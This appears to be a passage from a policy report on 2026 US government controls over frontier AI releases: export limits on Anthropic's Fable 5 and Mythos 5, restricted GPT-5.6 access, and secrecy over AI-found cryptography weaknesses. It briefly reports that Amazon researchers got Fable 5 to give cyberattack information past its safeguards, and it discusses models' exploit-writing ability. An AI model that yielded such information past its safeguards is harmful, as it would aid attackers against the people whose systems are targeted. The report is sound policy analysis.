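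Late that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). It was concerned about security and, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, about Anthropic having less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and kept negotiating (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). It later added about 150 organisations, so the objection did not stop the expansion for long.

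### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before other partners get them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on 11 June that Amazon's researchers had got the model to provide cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the order that followed, reports an official saying that the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

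Anthropic received that order on the evening of 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

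Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, though Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that the agency might still have earlier versions. The order did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models.

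Lutnick relied on two export rules, described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence when its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department often sends similar private letters about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

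The legal case had two weak points. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered Canadians as well as Russians. It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, because the customer receives answers, not the weights or the code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether it should matter that foreign customers could copy the model through distillation. The export rules already let companies share object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) with foreigners in the United States, even though an engineer can recover the source code from it with enough work. It is hard to see why the chance of laborious copying should matter more for an AI model.

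The argument for export controls is stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights probably count as technology. Export law might therefore apply to a purely internal model when the developer's foreign staff work on it, even if it can't restrict customers who only send prompts. Mayer Brown notes that a broad reading of the letter could require licences for such internal work.

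The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. About 100 American organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that they included government agencies as well as companies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW.

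### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*).

OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve customers one by one.

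Sam Altman told employees in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI wanted a more sustainable approach. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the process because that seemed the best way to reach a general release within weeks, while the government worked out a repeatable procedure.

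The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first companies got access. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions).

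That describes the executive order correctly. But if the official who spoke to Axios in June was right, Anthropic had just received an order after declining a request, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the same if it refused.

Thirteen days changed the capability gap by only about half a point on Epoch AI's index, at the recent pace. Less visible interventions may matter more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't name the models or explain what rejection involved. If the article is right, some models have stayed private because the government objected, and outsiders would probably think the developer made that decision.

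### Keeping findings secret

A company can withhold a model but publish its discoveries, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic did with its lattice papers. It can also sell a model but keep a discovery secret. On cryptography, the government was mainly concerned with discoveries rather than the models themselves.

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies did.

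HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a report by heise, reports that the NSA asked for this research to continue only in tightly defined teams, in close coordination with the agency. Neither account mentions a binding order.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December, confirming that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and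 internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

The companies did not announce a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one. They also did not identify the weak cryptography or promise to withhold any model from the market. They defended testing models for such abilities before release, and AFP concluded that they appeared to be continuing that work (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). That seems the natural reading, but they may have moved the work into smaller teams, as the NSA reportedly wanted.

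A finding is probably harder to contain than a model. Someone who steals a model's weights needs a lot of chips to run them, but a mathematical weakness might fit in a few pages or in one employee's memory. Others can also discover it independently, especially once they know it exists, as the rumour behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort showed. The public warning about encryption may have encouraged similar searches, but without it fewer organisations would hurry to replace the weak systems.

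### What other governments got

British officials knew about at least one of the cryptographic discoveries. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid and said there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics. But several governments have had trouble getting access to the model behind it.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the European Union had been pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos and that OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model in the meantime. By 1 June Anthropic had decided to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. The American order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The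 US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5 in September, as MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reported. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

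Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but only similar American organisations got Mythos 5.1 before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The export controls had ended two months earlier, and the reports do not show that Washington told Anthropic to exclude AISI. Anthropic may have decided this itself.

Anthropic also refused a request from a Chinese think tank, whose representative approached the company's staff at a closed meeting in Singapore. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relayed a New York Times report.

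A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries such as Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would address the problem ENISA had in June, because Anthropic could not promise a foreign customer access that the American government had forbidden. They would help less with Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic made the decision itself.

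### Arguments over government control

The best reason for a temporary limit is that it gives people time to repair their systems. In June an administration official told Axios that Anthropic's models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A few weeks is long enough for an agency that knows what to fix, but the slow repairs under Project Glasswing showed that it is too short for much of the open-source software that everyone depends on.

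Replacing encryption takes even longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have known about the weaknesses longer than almost anyone, yet they plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards only in the first half of 2027. A pause of two or three weeks would achieve little, but keeping the methods secret until organisations have switched could prevent real damage.

Officials also want to keep dangerous abilities from hostile states. Whether the June order did so depends on what Amazon found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while barely hindering attackers.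 The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

This secrecy is the most serious objection to how the government acted. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what standards he had applied, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process they thought the law required. In July the head of the department's export control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

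The R Street Institute argues that the order amounted to the mandatory approval that Trump had ruled out ten days earlier. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. A published standard would let companies prepare for limits and courts review them. Some details might have to stay secret, and the June executive order already relies on a classified test of hacking ability.

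Selective access can also give approved companies a better tool than competitors left off the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list for Mythos 5 "at any time", which gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the administration. There is no evidence that officials chose the organisations unfairly, but unfair choices would be hard to detect without published criteria.

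Limits on a few American companies may not stop others from developing the same abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Hacking ability has already spread quickly between companies. In June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it at writing exploits.

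Goldwasser's argument works better against a pause in research than against secrecy about its results. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, they may not learn which systems to replace, while their adversaries keep searching. But defenders don't need to know exactly how an attack works if they already have a safe replacement. Even a short period of secrecy is useful if they can install it before someone else finds the weakness.
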